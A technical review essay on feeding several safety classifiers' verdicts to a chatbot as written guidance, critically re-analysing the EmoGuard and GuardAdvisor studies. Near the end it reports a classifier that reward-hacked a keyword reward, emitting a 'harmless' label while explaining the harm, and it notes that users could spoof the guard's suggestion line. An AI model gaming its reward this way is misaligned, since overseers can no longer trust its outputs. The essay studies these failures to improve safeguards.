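# Combining the Outputs of Several Safety Classifiers into Guidance for a Dialogue Model

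## How safety signals become instructions

A safety classifier is a model that checks text for a kind of risk, such as abuse or talk of self-harm, and returns a verdict. Many chatbots run one alongside the language model that writes the replies. Some run several on the same conversation, so their developers have to decide what the chatbot should do with verdicts that may conflict. One approach is to turn the verdicts into a short written instruction and give it to the language model before it replies. Most published systems that do this are for emotional support or for companion characters, fictional personalities that people chat with for company, and most of the evidence about these systems comes from simulations and prototypes.

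### The path of a message

A user's message goes first to the analysers. Each analyser is a classifier, or a prompted general-purpose language model, that checks the conversation for one kind of risk or one state of the user and returns a signal. Signals differ considerably in form. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides which of several language models should answer a request. Each of its signals is a yes-or-no match with a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) specifies an alert of 0 or 1 and, if the alert is 1, a written warning for the assistant's next turn. Such a warning is already close to advice. One sample warning is that a realistic fake video of a public figure, made without consent, can infringe privacy.

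The aggregator combines the signals of all the analysers into one output. That output is guidance when it is text meant to shape the next replies. In *AutoRAS* (2026), a framework for building software agents, the aggregator is a language model. It receives the user's query and a list of safety signals, and must write safety guidance of at most two sentences and 100 characters. In one worked example, the signals "reasoning inconsistency" and "lost context" become an instruction to keep the reasoning consistent and preserve the context, which does little more than restate the signals as commands. In another, the list of signals is empty, but the model still writes guidance telling the agent to check its input and its arithmetic.

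The dialogue model, the language model that writes what the user sees, then reads the guidance together with the conversation. In symbols, analysers $a_1$ to $a_n$ read the conversation $x$ and return signals

$$s_i = a_i(x), \quad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

the aggregator $A$ produces the guidance

$$m = A(s_1, \dots, s_n),$$

and the dialogue model $f$ writes the reply

$$y = f(m, x).$$

The dialogue model receives the user's own words in $x$ even when the guidance is poor, but it receives the analysers' findings only through $m$.

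### Hard and soft gating

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, distinguish two ways of acting on a signal. Under hard gating the system blocks the dialogue model's reply, or replaces it with a fixed one, as soon as an analyser detects a risk. Where signals are scores, detection means that a score has passed a threshold. If $\tau_i$ is the threshold of analyser $a_i$ and $r$ is the fixed reply, a simple hard gate over several analysers is

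$$y = r \ \text{ if } s_i > \tau_i \text{ for any } i, \quad y = f(x) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Under soft gating, the dialogue model always replies, and its input includes guidance about any detected risk, so that $y = f(m, x)$. Huang and colleagues still class a system as rigid if it refuses the user and merely attaches the classifier's reasons to the refusal.

The choice between a hard and a soft gate matters most when an analyser is wrong. It can miss a real risk or raise a false alarm over a harmless message. At a hard gate, a false alarm blocks the whole answer, and a system with many false alarms over-refuses, meaning that it turns down or needlessly hedges requests it could safely answer. At a soft gate, the same error may only add a cautious phrase. However, nothing enforces a soft gate's guidance, so a dialogue model can receive a correct warning and still produce a harmful reply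 that a hard gate on the same signal would have stopped.

### The two-stage chatbots of 2020

Hard gating is the older design. Around 2020, researchers at Facebook were training chatbots on large collections of Reddit discussions, and the chatbots learned abusive language from them. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) tested several remedies, including a two-stage model in which a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the system sent a prewritten line instead. One version apologised for not knowing what to say and thanked the user for sharing. The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random. For example, when a crowdworker wrote about going to the park to steal people's belongings, the system offered to talk about Cheetos. The prewritten line became part of the conversation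 history, and the chat continued.

The team tested two classifiers, one for unsafe language and one for sensitive topics (politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships), alone and together. They also retrained the unsafe-language classifier on conversations in which crowdworkers had goaded a chatbot into offensive replies. The adversarial test used 180 more conversations of this kind, and three people judged each new reply. In a separate comparison, raters looked at ordinary chats and chose which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation.

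| Classifiers added to the chatbot | Acceptable replies, adversarial test | Subject changed, ordinary chat | Raters preferring it to the unprotected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Topic | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety and topic | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Retrained safety | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Retrained safety and topic | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

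The two classifiers caught different things. The safety classifier flagged only 9.61% of a set of 1,811 examples about the sensitive topics, so a developer who wanted both kinds of coverage needed both classifiers. But the retrained safety classifier on its own did better than the original pair and interrupted ordinary chat far less often, which is some reason to improve one classifier before adding another. However, it beat the pair by only about four conversations in 180, and its retraining data came from the same kind of goading as the test.

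Of these additions, only the topic classifier on its own made raters like the chatbot significantly less than the unprotected version. Xu and colleagues had already tuned its thresholds (0.55 for most topics, 0.7 for sexual content) to keep it from flagging too many ordinary conversations. They could not explain why the drop disappeared when they added the safety classifier. Their work also did not cover replies to people who say they intend to harm themselves, for whom a random change of subject is least suitable.

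### Why developers wanted something less blunt

Some of the pressure came from false alarms. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a safety classifier flagged as unsafe a chatbot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine. *CASPR* (2021), an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize contest for social chatbots, had to filter out potentially sensitive messages on subjects such as alcohol, finance and religion. Its developers compiled a long list of phrases, but conceded that treating every message with a listed word as sensitive was usually "overkill".

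A canned reply can also go badly when the analyser is right. Participants in the user study *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) complained that a chatbot's safety response was like a "brick wall", or that they felt "stonewalled". The stakes are higher when the user is in distress. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most found scripted warnings and referrals disruptive, and some felt rejected at a time of need. One woman had already called a crisis line without getting help, and the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals. A man whose message the chatbot had flagged began to avoid such subjects, so any analyser would then have had less information. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the participants wanted guardrails improved, not removed.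 The systematic review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* describes harsher cases, in which models ended conversations about suicide without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented.

Training the dialogue model to produce the canned line itself can make its other replies worse. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot to give a safe reply unaided, so that the separate classifier would seldom be needed. With one fixed line as the target, the chatbot became almost perfectly safe even in hostile conversations, but the overall score of its replies, from a model trained to predict human approval, fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to training on the same line too often, which leads the chatbot to use it in harmless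 conversations. The score returned to 90.4% when they varied the line and penalised its use where nothing was wrong.

Huang and colleagues also object that the people who train a safety classifier may have different goals from the people who deploy the chatbot, a problem that would remain even if the classifier were very accurate. If the classifier's training rewards refusal and the chatbot is a creative assistant, a hard gate will refuse requests that the chatbot's own rules allow.

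Some systems still use hard gating, which is probably good enough for a shop's returns desk. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, a tutorial for its guardrail software, sets up a customer-service bot that answers a request for a joke about quantum gravity with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that". In Liu and colleagues' router, a match on a safety signal can trigger a fixed reply before any language model runs.

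### Separate analysers, run in parallel

In *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I*, Wei, Li and Ding (2025) advise against having one language model do every analysis in a single pass unless it is very capable. Their system, built at Alibaba for lifelike chat characters, uses separate modules to track the emotions and interests of the user and the character, with no special attention to safety. The modules' findings form a "dynamic instruction" for the models that write the reply. The reasons for splitting the work apply fairly directly to checking for several safety risks. Each task becomes simpler, so a smaller and cheaper model can do it, and the tasks can run at the same time. Splitting also keeps one finding from influencing another. A language model generates each word based on all the words before it, so in a single pass its verdict on the first risk affects its verdict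 on the next.

The evidence for that last point is limited. Wei and colleagues mention tests that confirmed the interference but give no figures. In their evaluation, 6 volunteers chatted with the character and 12 others rated samples of the conversations. The evaluation included no ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed.

If analyser $a_i$ takes time $d_i$, running the analysers in sequence delays the reply by $d_1 + \dots + d_n$, while running them in parallel delays it by only the largest $d_i$. Liu and colleagues give times of 10 to 120 milliseconds for each of their learned classifiers and under one millisecond for simple checks such as keyword matching. Four classifiers at the slow end would take 480 milliseconds in sequence and 120 in parallel. Liu and colleagues' router also skips any signal that no active rule uses. An analyser that is a large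 language model will take longer, and the reply has to wait for it even if the other analysers have finished.

According to NVIDIA, parallel running suits independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside model to respond. Checks that compete for the same processor may be no faster in parallel. A check that alters the message, for instance by deleting a name, should run in sequence, because otherwise the result depends on which check finishes first. Parallel running has another drawback for safety work. The analysers cannot use one another's findings, so only the aggregator or the dialogue model can connect two signals.

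### Four design choices

Systems built from these parts differ in what each analyser returns, how the aggregator combines the signals, where the guidance goes and how often the system renews it.

The form of the signals limits how a system can combine them. A score is easy to compare with a threshold but doesn't include reasons. Written findings do, but the system then needs a way to read them. Liu and colleagues join match flags with "and", "or" and "not", a method that gives the same result every time and that a developer can inspect. *AutoRAS* instead leaves the wording to a language model.

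A system can place guidance directly before the user's message, as Huang and colleagues do, or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the dialogue model. It can write new guidance for every message, only after an alert, or at intervals. Wei and colleagues run one of their modules after the character has finished replying, in time for the next turn. The user does not have to wait for it, but its findings do not take the user's next message into account.

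### An invented example

The following case is invented, as are its numbers. It is useful for comparing designs because its signals point in different directions and a short summary of them can easily drop something important. A user of a companion app writes that his brother says his tablets are poisoning him. He has stopped taking them, he feels calm for the first time, and he has been giving his books away. Four analysers read the message in parallel and return a score each:

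| Analyser | Signal |
|---|---|
| Calm mood | 0.80 |
| Possible false belief | 0.55 |
| Stopped prescribed medicine | 0.70 |
| Self-harm risk | 0.35 |

The threshold for self-harm risk is 0.50, so the fourth score does not count as a detection.

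## EmoGuard: three analysers and a manager for companion characters

EmoGuard is a safeguard for companion characters. Its three analysers write comments on the conversation, rather than returning scores as the analysers in the invented example do, and an aggregator condenses the comments into advice for the character. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents EmoGuard as a layer that a developer can add between the user and an existing chatbot. The paper opens with the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a character on the companion platform Character.AI.

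Hard gating works badly for companion characters. Some of the most popular are villains who are rude in almost every line, and a gate that blocked each rude line would remove most of the character. EmoGuard is a soft gate, and its advice has to make the replies less harmful while keeping the character recognisable.

### Advice every three turns

The Emotion Watcher checks the user's messages for distress, frustration or struggle. The Thought Refiner checks the user's reasoning for contradictions, biases and distorted conclusions. The Dialog Guide suggests how the character could respond to the user's worries and keep the conversation supportive. The aggregator, which Qiu and colleagues call the Manager, summarises all three outputs in a short guide that should also suit the character's personality.

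The Emotion Watcher and the Thought Refiner describe the user, while the Dialog Guide gives advice about the character. The Manager has to turn the descriptions into advice and combine this with the Dialog Guide's advice. How it does so is unclear, because Qiu and colleagues do not print its prompt. *AutoRAS* caps the length of its guidance, but they give no length limit for the Manager and no rule about which analyser takes priority. They also do not name the language model behind the modules or explain where the advice goes in a conversation on Character.AI, whose servers they could not access.

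The modules run after every third turn, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. Let $m_k$ be the advice that the Manager writes after turn $3k$, with $m_0$ empty. If each piece of advice stands until the next one replaces it, the reply in turn $t$ is

$$y_t = f\left(m_{\lfloor (t-1)/3 \rfloor},\, x_t\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. In a ten-turn conversation the character gets new advice three times, after turns 3, 6 and 9. This is much cheaper than running four modules for every message, but the advice can be out of date when it matters.

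If the man in the invented example writes about his tablets and his books in turn 4, EmoGuard does not read the conversation until after turn 6, so the character answers him three times with advice that predates his message. When the modules do run, the Emotion Watcher may find little, because he reports feeling calm. The Thought Refiner may comment on his belief that the tablets are poisonous. No module is specifically assigned to notice that someone has stopped a medicine or shows signs of planning self-harm. But EmoGuard has no threshold at this stage, so it does not automatically discard a weak sign the way the 0.50 threshold discarded the self-harm score. An analyser could mention the books, but if the Manager dropped the remark, nothing else in EmoGuard would catch the risk. Qiu and colleagues accept that real use would require expert oversight and emergency safeguards.

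### The published example

The one piece of guidance that Qiu and colleagues publish is for Alex Volkov, a domineering and manipulative chief executive. Without EmoGuard, Alex tells the user that she is wasting his time. She apologises and says she had hoped he could point her in the right direction, and he snaps that he doesn't give handouts. The guidance has three headings:

| Heading | Advice to the character |
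|---|---|
| Tone and emotion handling | Be calm and slightly less detached |
| Logical approach | Point out the power that comes from close relationships |
| Conversational flow | Move the conversation towards balancing personal power with such relationships |

The headings match the three analysers, which suggests that the Manager shortens each output and sets them side by side. The advice also suits the character. Alex cares about power, so the guide presents friendship as a source of power, which he could recommend without sounding like a counsellor. But the three parts agree here, so the example doesn't show what the Manager does when one analyser's findings call for comforting the user and another's call for challenging the user's thinking.

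The guarded reply is milder than the original, but it is an odd example of success. Alex says that "everyone feels vulnerable at times, but only the weak let it control them", and tells the user to rise above her feelings. A user with depression could easily take this to confirm that she is weak. The part of the reply that Qiu and colleagues print does not mention close relationships, so the character seems to have followed only the advice on tone, which a soft gate cannot prevent. The original and guarded replies also appear to answer different messages, so comparing them only loosely shows what the advice changed.

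Qiu and colleagues conclude from this example that EmoGuard can reduce the risk without changing the character's identity. They did not measure whether guarded characters stay in character, for instance by asking regular users to compare the replies.

### Updating the analysers after failures

Each analyser has a profile, apparently a text that tells it what to look for. Qiu and colleagues update the profiles in a loop that they call iterative training, although they describe no change to the weights of any model. A set of simulated patients first talks to the character about every topic on a list. The system then picks out the conversations after which a patient's score on a psychological questionnaire rose by more than a set amount. A language model in the role of a psychologist reads these conversations and lists what may have caused the harm, such as phrasing that unsettled the patient.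 Finally, the system merges the causes with all earlier versions of the profiles. If $P_k$ is the set of profiles in round $k$ and $C_k$ the causes found in that round,

$$P_{k+1} = \text{merge}(P_0, \dots, P_k, C_k).$$

Keeping every earlier version should stop a new lesson from displacing an old one, although repeated merging can itself lose or blur text.

The team's analysis of unguarded characters shows the kinds of cause that the loop can pick up. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, played the psychologist and found, on average, about 28 instances of a character encouraging isolation, 26 of reinforcing the user's negative beliefs, 23 of lacking empathy, 19 of a harsh or extreme tone, and 17 of failing to offer useful ways to cope. The guidance for Alex about close relationships seems to directly address the most frequent of these, encouraging isolation.

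In the published description, the loop updates the three analysers but not the Manager, which is a weakness in a system with an aggregator. Suppose the Emotion Watcher detects despair, the Manager omits it from the summary and the patient gets worse. The loop would then revise the Emotion Watcher, which had worked correctly, and the Manager could make the same omission again. The loop also learns only from conversations in which scores rose. If the advice made a character dull or needlessly cautious, no score would rise, so the profiles would not change.

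### How the simulated patients work

Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard with EmoEval, their system for measuring whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users. EmoEval uses language models, mostly GPT-4o, to simulate patients with symptoms of depression, delusion or psychosis. Each simulated patient follows a description of a person's core beliefs, habits of thought and ways of coping. Two licensed clinical psychologists wrote the descriptions, drawing on summaries of therapy sessions but not on the records of real patients.

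In each condition, three patients each had eight ten-turn conversations with each character, for a total of 24 per character. From the fourth turn, the Dialog Manager could change the subject once the patient seemed to have dealt with the current one. It also steered towards ethically sensitive subjects to see whether the character would break its own rules, so the conversations were a harder test for the character than ordinary chat.

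Before and after each conversation, the patients with depression filled in the PHQ-9, a clinical questionnaire with nine questions and a total score from 0 to 27. Qiu and colleagues report two kinds of deterioration, which fit one formula. For $N$ conversations,

$$R_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(S_i^{\text{after}} - S_i^{\text{before}} \geq c\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the patient's score and the term in the sum is 1 if the score rose by at least $c$ points, and 0 if not. With $c = 1$ the rate counts any rise. With $c = 5$ it counts rises that clinicians regard as significant, a limit that comes from research on monitoring people in treatment for depression. The reports call these rates shares of patients, but with three patients per condition they can only be shares of conversations.

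The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, including sleep and appetite, which ten turns of chat can hardly change in a person. The simulated patient fills in the second questionnaire with the conversation as an input, so a rise in the score partly reflects how gloomy the language model rates the transcript. EmoEval also had no control condition, such as a neutral chatbot. On the questionnaire for delusions, more than 90% of conversations made the patient worse on average, and without a control it is unclear how much of that, if any, came from the simulation itself. These faults matter less when comparing the same character with and without EmoGuard, since they affect both sides.

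### The falls to zero

For the main test, Qiu and colleagues chose two characters in settings where significant rises in depression scores had been relatively common. One was Alex Volkov in a conversational style called Roar, which mixes fast replies with strategic reasoning. The other was the Possessive Demon, a human host under a demon's control, in a quicker and wittier style called Meow. With EmoGuard in its original, untrained form, the share of conversations with a rise of at least 5 points fell from 9.4% to 0% for Alex and from 4.2% to 0% for the Demon. Smaller rises also became less common.

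The Demon's 4.2% is one conversation in 24, so its result is a fall from one conversation to none, which would not be surprising even if EmoGuard did nothing. Alex's 9.4% can't come from 24 conversations, since two would be 8.3% and three would be 12.5%. The smallest sample that gives 9.4% is 32, with three significant rises. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives $p = 0.24$ for 3 of 32 against 0 of 32, so if EmoGuard had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

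A result of zero also leaves more room for harm than it seems to. If the true rate of significant rises is $q$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in 24 is $(1-q)^{24}$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117.$$

A result of 0 of 24 is thus compatible with a true rate of about 12%, which is higher than either untreated rate in this test.

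The uncertainty is larger still because the conversations are not independent. Each patient has the same beliefs and history in all eight of their conversations, and a patient who is easily hurt will tend to be hurt more than once. A common correction divides the number of conversations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between two conversations with the same patient. Qiu and colleagues do not report $\rho$. If it were 0.3, the 24 conversations would be about as informative as 8 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 32%.

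The untreated rates are in doubt. In their earlier survey of characters, Qiu and colleagues found significant rises in 29.2% of Alex's conversations in the Roar style, or 7 of 24, and they repeat this figure when explaining why they chose him. A few lines later, they give his untreated rate as 9.4%. The Demon's reported untreated rate likewise changes from 8.3% to 4.2%. With the higher baseline for Alex, comparing 7 of 24 with 0 of 24 gives $p = 0.009$, so the strength of his result depends on which baseline is used.

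The most likely explanation is that the team ran new untreated conversations for the second test. Lower rates would then be expected, because the team had picked settings with high rates, and high rates in a small sample are partly luck that a second run will not repeat. In that case, the lower figures would be the fair baseline, and the main test alone would be weak evidence that EmoGuard prevents severe deterioration.

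After one round of the training loop, the share of Alex's conversations with a rise of more than three points fell further, from 8.3% to 0%, or from two conversations to none if there were 24. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.49$, so the drop is no evidence that the training helped. Qiu and colleagues also do not mention holding out any patients for the final measurement. If they trained and tested on the same three patients, the new profiles may suit those patients better than anyone else.

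### Characters built on GPT-4o

Character.AI does not disclose what model its characters use, so to test models they could name, Qiu and colleagues wrote their own versions of five popular characters for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Without EmoGuard, more than half of the conversations in every condition ended with a higher (worse) score, with averages from 52.5% to 64.2%. These figures include rises of any size, so they are not comparable with the Character.AI rates, which include only significant rises.

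The team then added EmoGuard to one of the five characters, Sukuna, a cruel and arrogant villain. The untrained version reduced deterioration only moderately, and the team wrote that "the risks remain substantial". After at most two rounds of the training loop, deterioration rates had fallen by more than half for both models in all three conditions.

This is better evidence for the training loop than the test with Alex, because there was more deterioration to remove. In the survey of the five characters, between 45.8% and 70.8% of Sukuna's conversations ended with a worse score, depending on the model and the condition. If the EmoGuard test started from the highest rate, the number of conversations that ended with a worse score fell from 17 of 24 to 8 or fewer, and $p$ is about 0.02 or lower. If it started from the lowest rate, a fall by half could still be due to chance. But all the results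 are in the same direction, and they include delusion and psychosis, which the main test on Character.AI left out even though delusion scores had worsened most often on that platform.

The results also suggest that the advice has a more modest effect than the main test implied. Halving the 70.8% rate would still leave about a third of conversations with a worse score. The main test reported zeros, but it counted only severe rises in depression.

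### The ablation and its ambiguous label

To see what each module contributes, Qiu and colleagues switched modules off one at a time and had the simulated patients talk to Sukuna on Character.AI in the Meow style. They report the percentage of conversations with a significant rise in depression. Each of the five percentages is consistent with a sample of 24 conversations. The last column gives the $p$-value from Fisher's test comparing each result with that of the complete system.

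| Version | Deterioration | Conversations out of 24 | $p$ against complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EmoGuard | 33.3% | 8 | 0.004 |
| Without Emotion Watcher | 8.3% | 2 | 0.49 |
| Without Thought Refiner | 4.2% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Without "Dialog Manager" | 20.8% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Complete EmoGuard | 0.0% | 0 | – |

The difference between no EmoGuard and the complete system is fairly convincing, although the shared patients weaken it somewhat. The differences between modules are not convincing, because two conversations against none, or one against none, is no evidence that the Emotion Watcher or the Thought Refiner adds anything. These figures therefore can't tell a developer who wants a cheaper system whether either module is safe to drop. The 20.8% in the fourth row looks more serious, but its $p$-value is only just below 0.05 and would not remain significant after correction for three such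 comparisons. The 20.8% is also compatible with no protection, since 5 of 24 against 8 of 24 gives $p = 0.52$.

The label in that row is ambiguous, because EmoGuard has a Dialog Guide and a Manager but no Dialog Manager. It more likely means the Dialog Guide, since the row comes after the Emotion Watcher and the Thought Refiner, matching the order in which Qiu and colleagues introduce their analysers. If so, the ablation covers all three analysers but never tests the Manager, so there is no evidence that condensing the analyses works better than giving all of them to the character.

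If the label means the Manager, the untested module is the Dialog Guide. It would also be unclear whether the character received the three full analyses while the Manager was off, or nothing, since the Manager is the only module that passes advice to the character. Only a run with the full analyses would show what condensing them contributes.

A third possibility, which seems unlikely, is that the ablation removed EmoEval's Dialog Manager, the component that steers conversations towards sensitive subjects. Qiu and colleagues present the ablation as a test of EmoGuard's own parts. Removing the Dialog Manager should also make the conversations less provocative, so it is hard to see why deterioration would rise from 0% to 20.8%.

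The 33.3% rate without EmoGuard is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. For the same character in the same style, the survey found significant rises in 4.2% of conversations and rises of any size in 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain a change from 1 of 24 to 8 of 24 ($p = 0.02$), but it could explain the difference between 12 of 24 and 8 of 24 ($p = 0.38$). Perhaps the ablation counted every rise and the description is wrong, or perhaps Character.AI changed the character between the two runs. If the ablation did count every rise, the complete system's zero is more impressive than it appears, because no patient got worse by even one point.

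### A different model behind the patients

Qiu and colleagues repeated the depression survey with patients played by Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to check whether their findings depended on GPT-4o. They kept the same characters, styles and procedure, and did not use EmoGuard. The table gives the share of conversations with a rise of at least 5 points.

| Character and style | Patients played by GPT-4o | Patients played by Claude 3 Haiku |
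|---|---|---|
| Possessive Demon, Meow | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Sukuna, Meow | 4.2% | 54.2% |
| Alex Volkov, Meow | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| Possessive Demon, Roar | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| Sukuna, Roar | 8.3% | 45.8% |
| Alex Volkov, Roar | 29.2% | 50.0% |

Conversations with these characters often raise the scores with both models, but the trends that Qiu and colleagues describe as consistent are so only in that broad sense. Alex in the Meow style was the safest of the six settings with GPT-4o, with no significant rise in 24 conversations, but showed significant rises in 11 of 24 with Claude 3 Haiku. The Roar style led to a rise of any size in more conversations than Meow with GPT-4o (44.8% against 34.4%), but in fewer with Claude 3 Haiku (82.3% against 88.0%). The 88.0% average includes one character whose percentages fit 19 conversations instead of 24, and Qiu and colleagues do not explain the missing five.

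The two models start with similarly depressed patients but differ in how those patients respond to ten turns of harsh conversation, which is what EmoEval measures. When both models filled in the PHQ-9 for 50 patient descriptions, their average totals were 17.02 and 17.12. In a separate check on one patient, their answers matched on all nine questions. Matching starting scores are therefore weak evidence that two simulators will agree about harm. Despite the similar totals for the 50 patients, the models also differed on the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, where GPT-4o averaged 0.68 out of 3 and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 0.98.

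A developer therefore cannot use any of the absolute rates to estimate how often these characters harm people, rank characters by risk, or decide which ones need a safeguard. Comparisons with and without EmoGuard are more reliable, as long as the same model plays the patients in both conditions. The strongest comparison is for Sukuna, where deterioration fell from 8 of 24 conversations without EmoGuard to none with it, a result that holds for every measure of deterioration the team used. Together with the tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, this is reasonable evidence that regular written advice can make a hostile character less harmful to patients played by GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues did not test EmoGuard with patients played by Claude 3 Haiku, where there would have been far more deterioration to prevent.

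## Guardian-as-an-Advisor: one warning placed before the user's message

In Guardian-as-an-Advisor, Huang and colleagues train a single model, GuardAdvisor, to check a message for every kind of risk and write the guidance itself, so there is no separate aggregator. EmoGuard needs one, its Manager, because three analysers comment on the same conversation. GuardAdvisor is a soft gate for general-purpose assistants. Its training and test data are mostly factual questions, offensive requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), with very little from people in distress.

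### The enlarged prompt

For a user's query $x$, GuardAdvisor returns a label $c$ and a short explanation $e$. The system joins both to the query, and the dialogue model $f$ answers the result:

$$\tilde{x} = [\text{RISK} = c;\ \text{EXPLANATION} = e] \,\Vert\, x, \qquad y = f(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of text. If GuardAdvisor finds nothing to remark on, the system passes on the query unchanged and the dialogue model replies as if there were no safeguard.

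Unlike this formula, the template in Huang and colleagues' appendix puts the user's query before the advice, which follows on a line that introduces the guard model's "suggestions". Huang and colleagues did not test whether the order matters. The template does not mark where the user's words end, so a user could presumably add a similar line with reassuring suggestions of their own.

GuardAdvisor's "suggestions" are also closer to descriptions of risk than to advice. The team produced its training explanations by asking DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe in 30 to 100 words why a query raises a given concern. For example, the explanation for a request about terrorist methods describes the harm that an answer could enable, but the published part does not tell the dialogue model to refuse or suggest what to offer instead. The dialogue model has to turn the description into advice itself,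 a step that the Manager handles in EmoGuard.

### Why the label has only two values

Many safety classifiers sort queries into categories such as privacy, toxicity or misuse. Huang and colleagues object that real queries often involve several risks. A request for help finding an ex-partner's new address could involve both privacy and stalking, but a classifier limited to one category would report only one of them. GuardAdvisor therefore labels each query only "harmful" or "harmless" and names all the risks that apply in its explanation.

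This argument is stronger against a classifier that must pick one category than against a set of analysers that can each raise an alarm. The team did not train a version with category labels, so there is no evidence that two labels work better. Having only two labels also makes the label less useful to a developer, because a simple rule cannot send privacy problems to one procedure and self-harm to another unless a further component reads the explanation.

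The second reason for the design is that harmless messages can also lead to bad replies. A user might ask for a live weather forecast for Paris, which a model without internet access cannot give. GuardAdvisor labels the query harmless but adds a note on honesty, which warns that presenting outdated information as current would be misleading. For queries with typos, slang or odd spacing, it adds a note on robustness. In one published example, several words of a question are in spaced capitals ("O B J E C T S"), and the note includes a cleaned-up version of the question. Only a query with the plain label "harmless" reaches the dialogue model without a note.

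In the invented example, the man with the tablets would probably get this plain label. He asks for nothing dangerous, and the harmful training data consists of toxicity, jailbreaks and privacy violations. Some of the toxicity data may concern self-harm, but the only training set explicitly about mental health contributes 100 queries, all labelled harmless. The dialogue model would then receive no guidance about the medicine, the belief or the books.

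### Training in two stages

The training data come from GuardSet, a collection of over 208,000 queries that Huang and colleagues assembled from more than 55 public datasets. The training part has about 103,700 harmful queries, 82,300 plain harmless ones, 9,200 with noisy text and 5,100 that test honesty. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each explanation knowing the label in advance, so it would have justified a wrong label too. GPT-4o-mini then discarded explanations that did not fit their labels, but this cannot catch a wrong label with a matching explanation. Wrong labels seem rare, however. Two people checked 128 examples, and one agreed with every label while the other disagreed with one.

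In the first stage, supervised learning, an open model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) learns to reproduce the label and explanation for each query. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \pi(c_i \mid x_i) + \log \pi(e_i \mid x_i, c_i)\right].$$

The model generates the label first and then an explanation that depends on it, so nothing in the explanation can change the label.

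With more supervised training data, the model flagged more queries as harmful, including harmless ones. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 150,000 examples, accuracy on harmful queries rose from 91.5% to 96.7%, but accuracy on harmless ones fell from 84.1% to 75.7%. The model therefore wrongly flagged about one in four harmless queries, up from one in six, while the average of the two accuracies fell only slightly, from 87.8% to 86.2%.

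The second stage, reinforcement learning, was meant to correct this. For each query the model writes a group of $K$ answers, and each answer $k$ earns a reward $R_k$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The training then strengthens answers that beat the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j.$$

If three answers out of four are right, each of the three scores 0.25 and the wrong one scores −0.75. A penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version. The team also had to include harmless queries from datasets not used in the first stage. Without them, the model earned almost perfect rewards in training but did worse on harmless queries in the test.

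| Training | Accuracy on harmless queries | Accuracy on harmful queries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 68.99% | 97.78% |
| With reinforcement learning, 1 new harmless dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% |
| With 7 new harmless datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.08% | 85.95% |

The team regards the last version as the best compromise. It cut errors on harmless queries from 31% to 5%, but errors on harmful ones rose from 2% to 14% (from roughly 70 to 430 of the 3,063 in the test set). That would be a sensible choice for a hard gate. False alarms do less harm at a soft gate like this one, so a developer might reasonably prefer an earlier version, provided that needless warnings do little damage.

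### When the label and the explanation disagree

The reinforcement learning went wrong when the team based the reward on matching keywords. The reward rose nearly to its maximum within the first six training steps because the model had learned to earn it without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. In the published example, a user asks for places in the UK that don't check the age of people buying alcohol. GuardAdvisor labels the query harmless and then explains at length why it is harmful. The reward depended only on whether the output contained the right label string, so the contradiction didn't lower it.

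This error would be serious in a working system. Because the label is "harmless", the system would forward the query unchanged and discard an explanation that had correctly identified the problem. If the label were harmful but the explanation described the query as harmless, the dialogue model would receive a warning along with reasons to ignore it.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword reward with one assigned by a language model acting as judge. An answer now earns a reward only if it contains exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation supports the label and broadly agrees with the reference explanation. Their evidence for the judge is a graph of both rewards over the first six steps, in which the keyword reward climbs much faster, showing that it was easy to game. They do not report how often the finished model still contradicts itself, although their accuracy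 figures count such answers as wrong.

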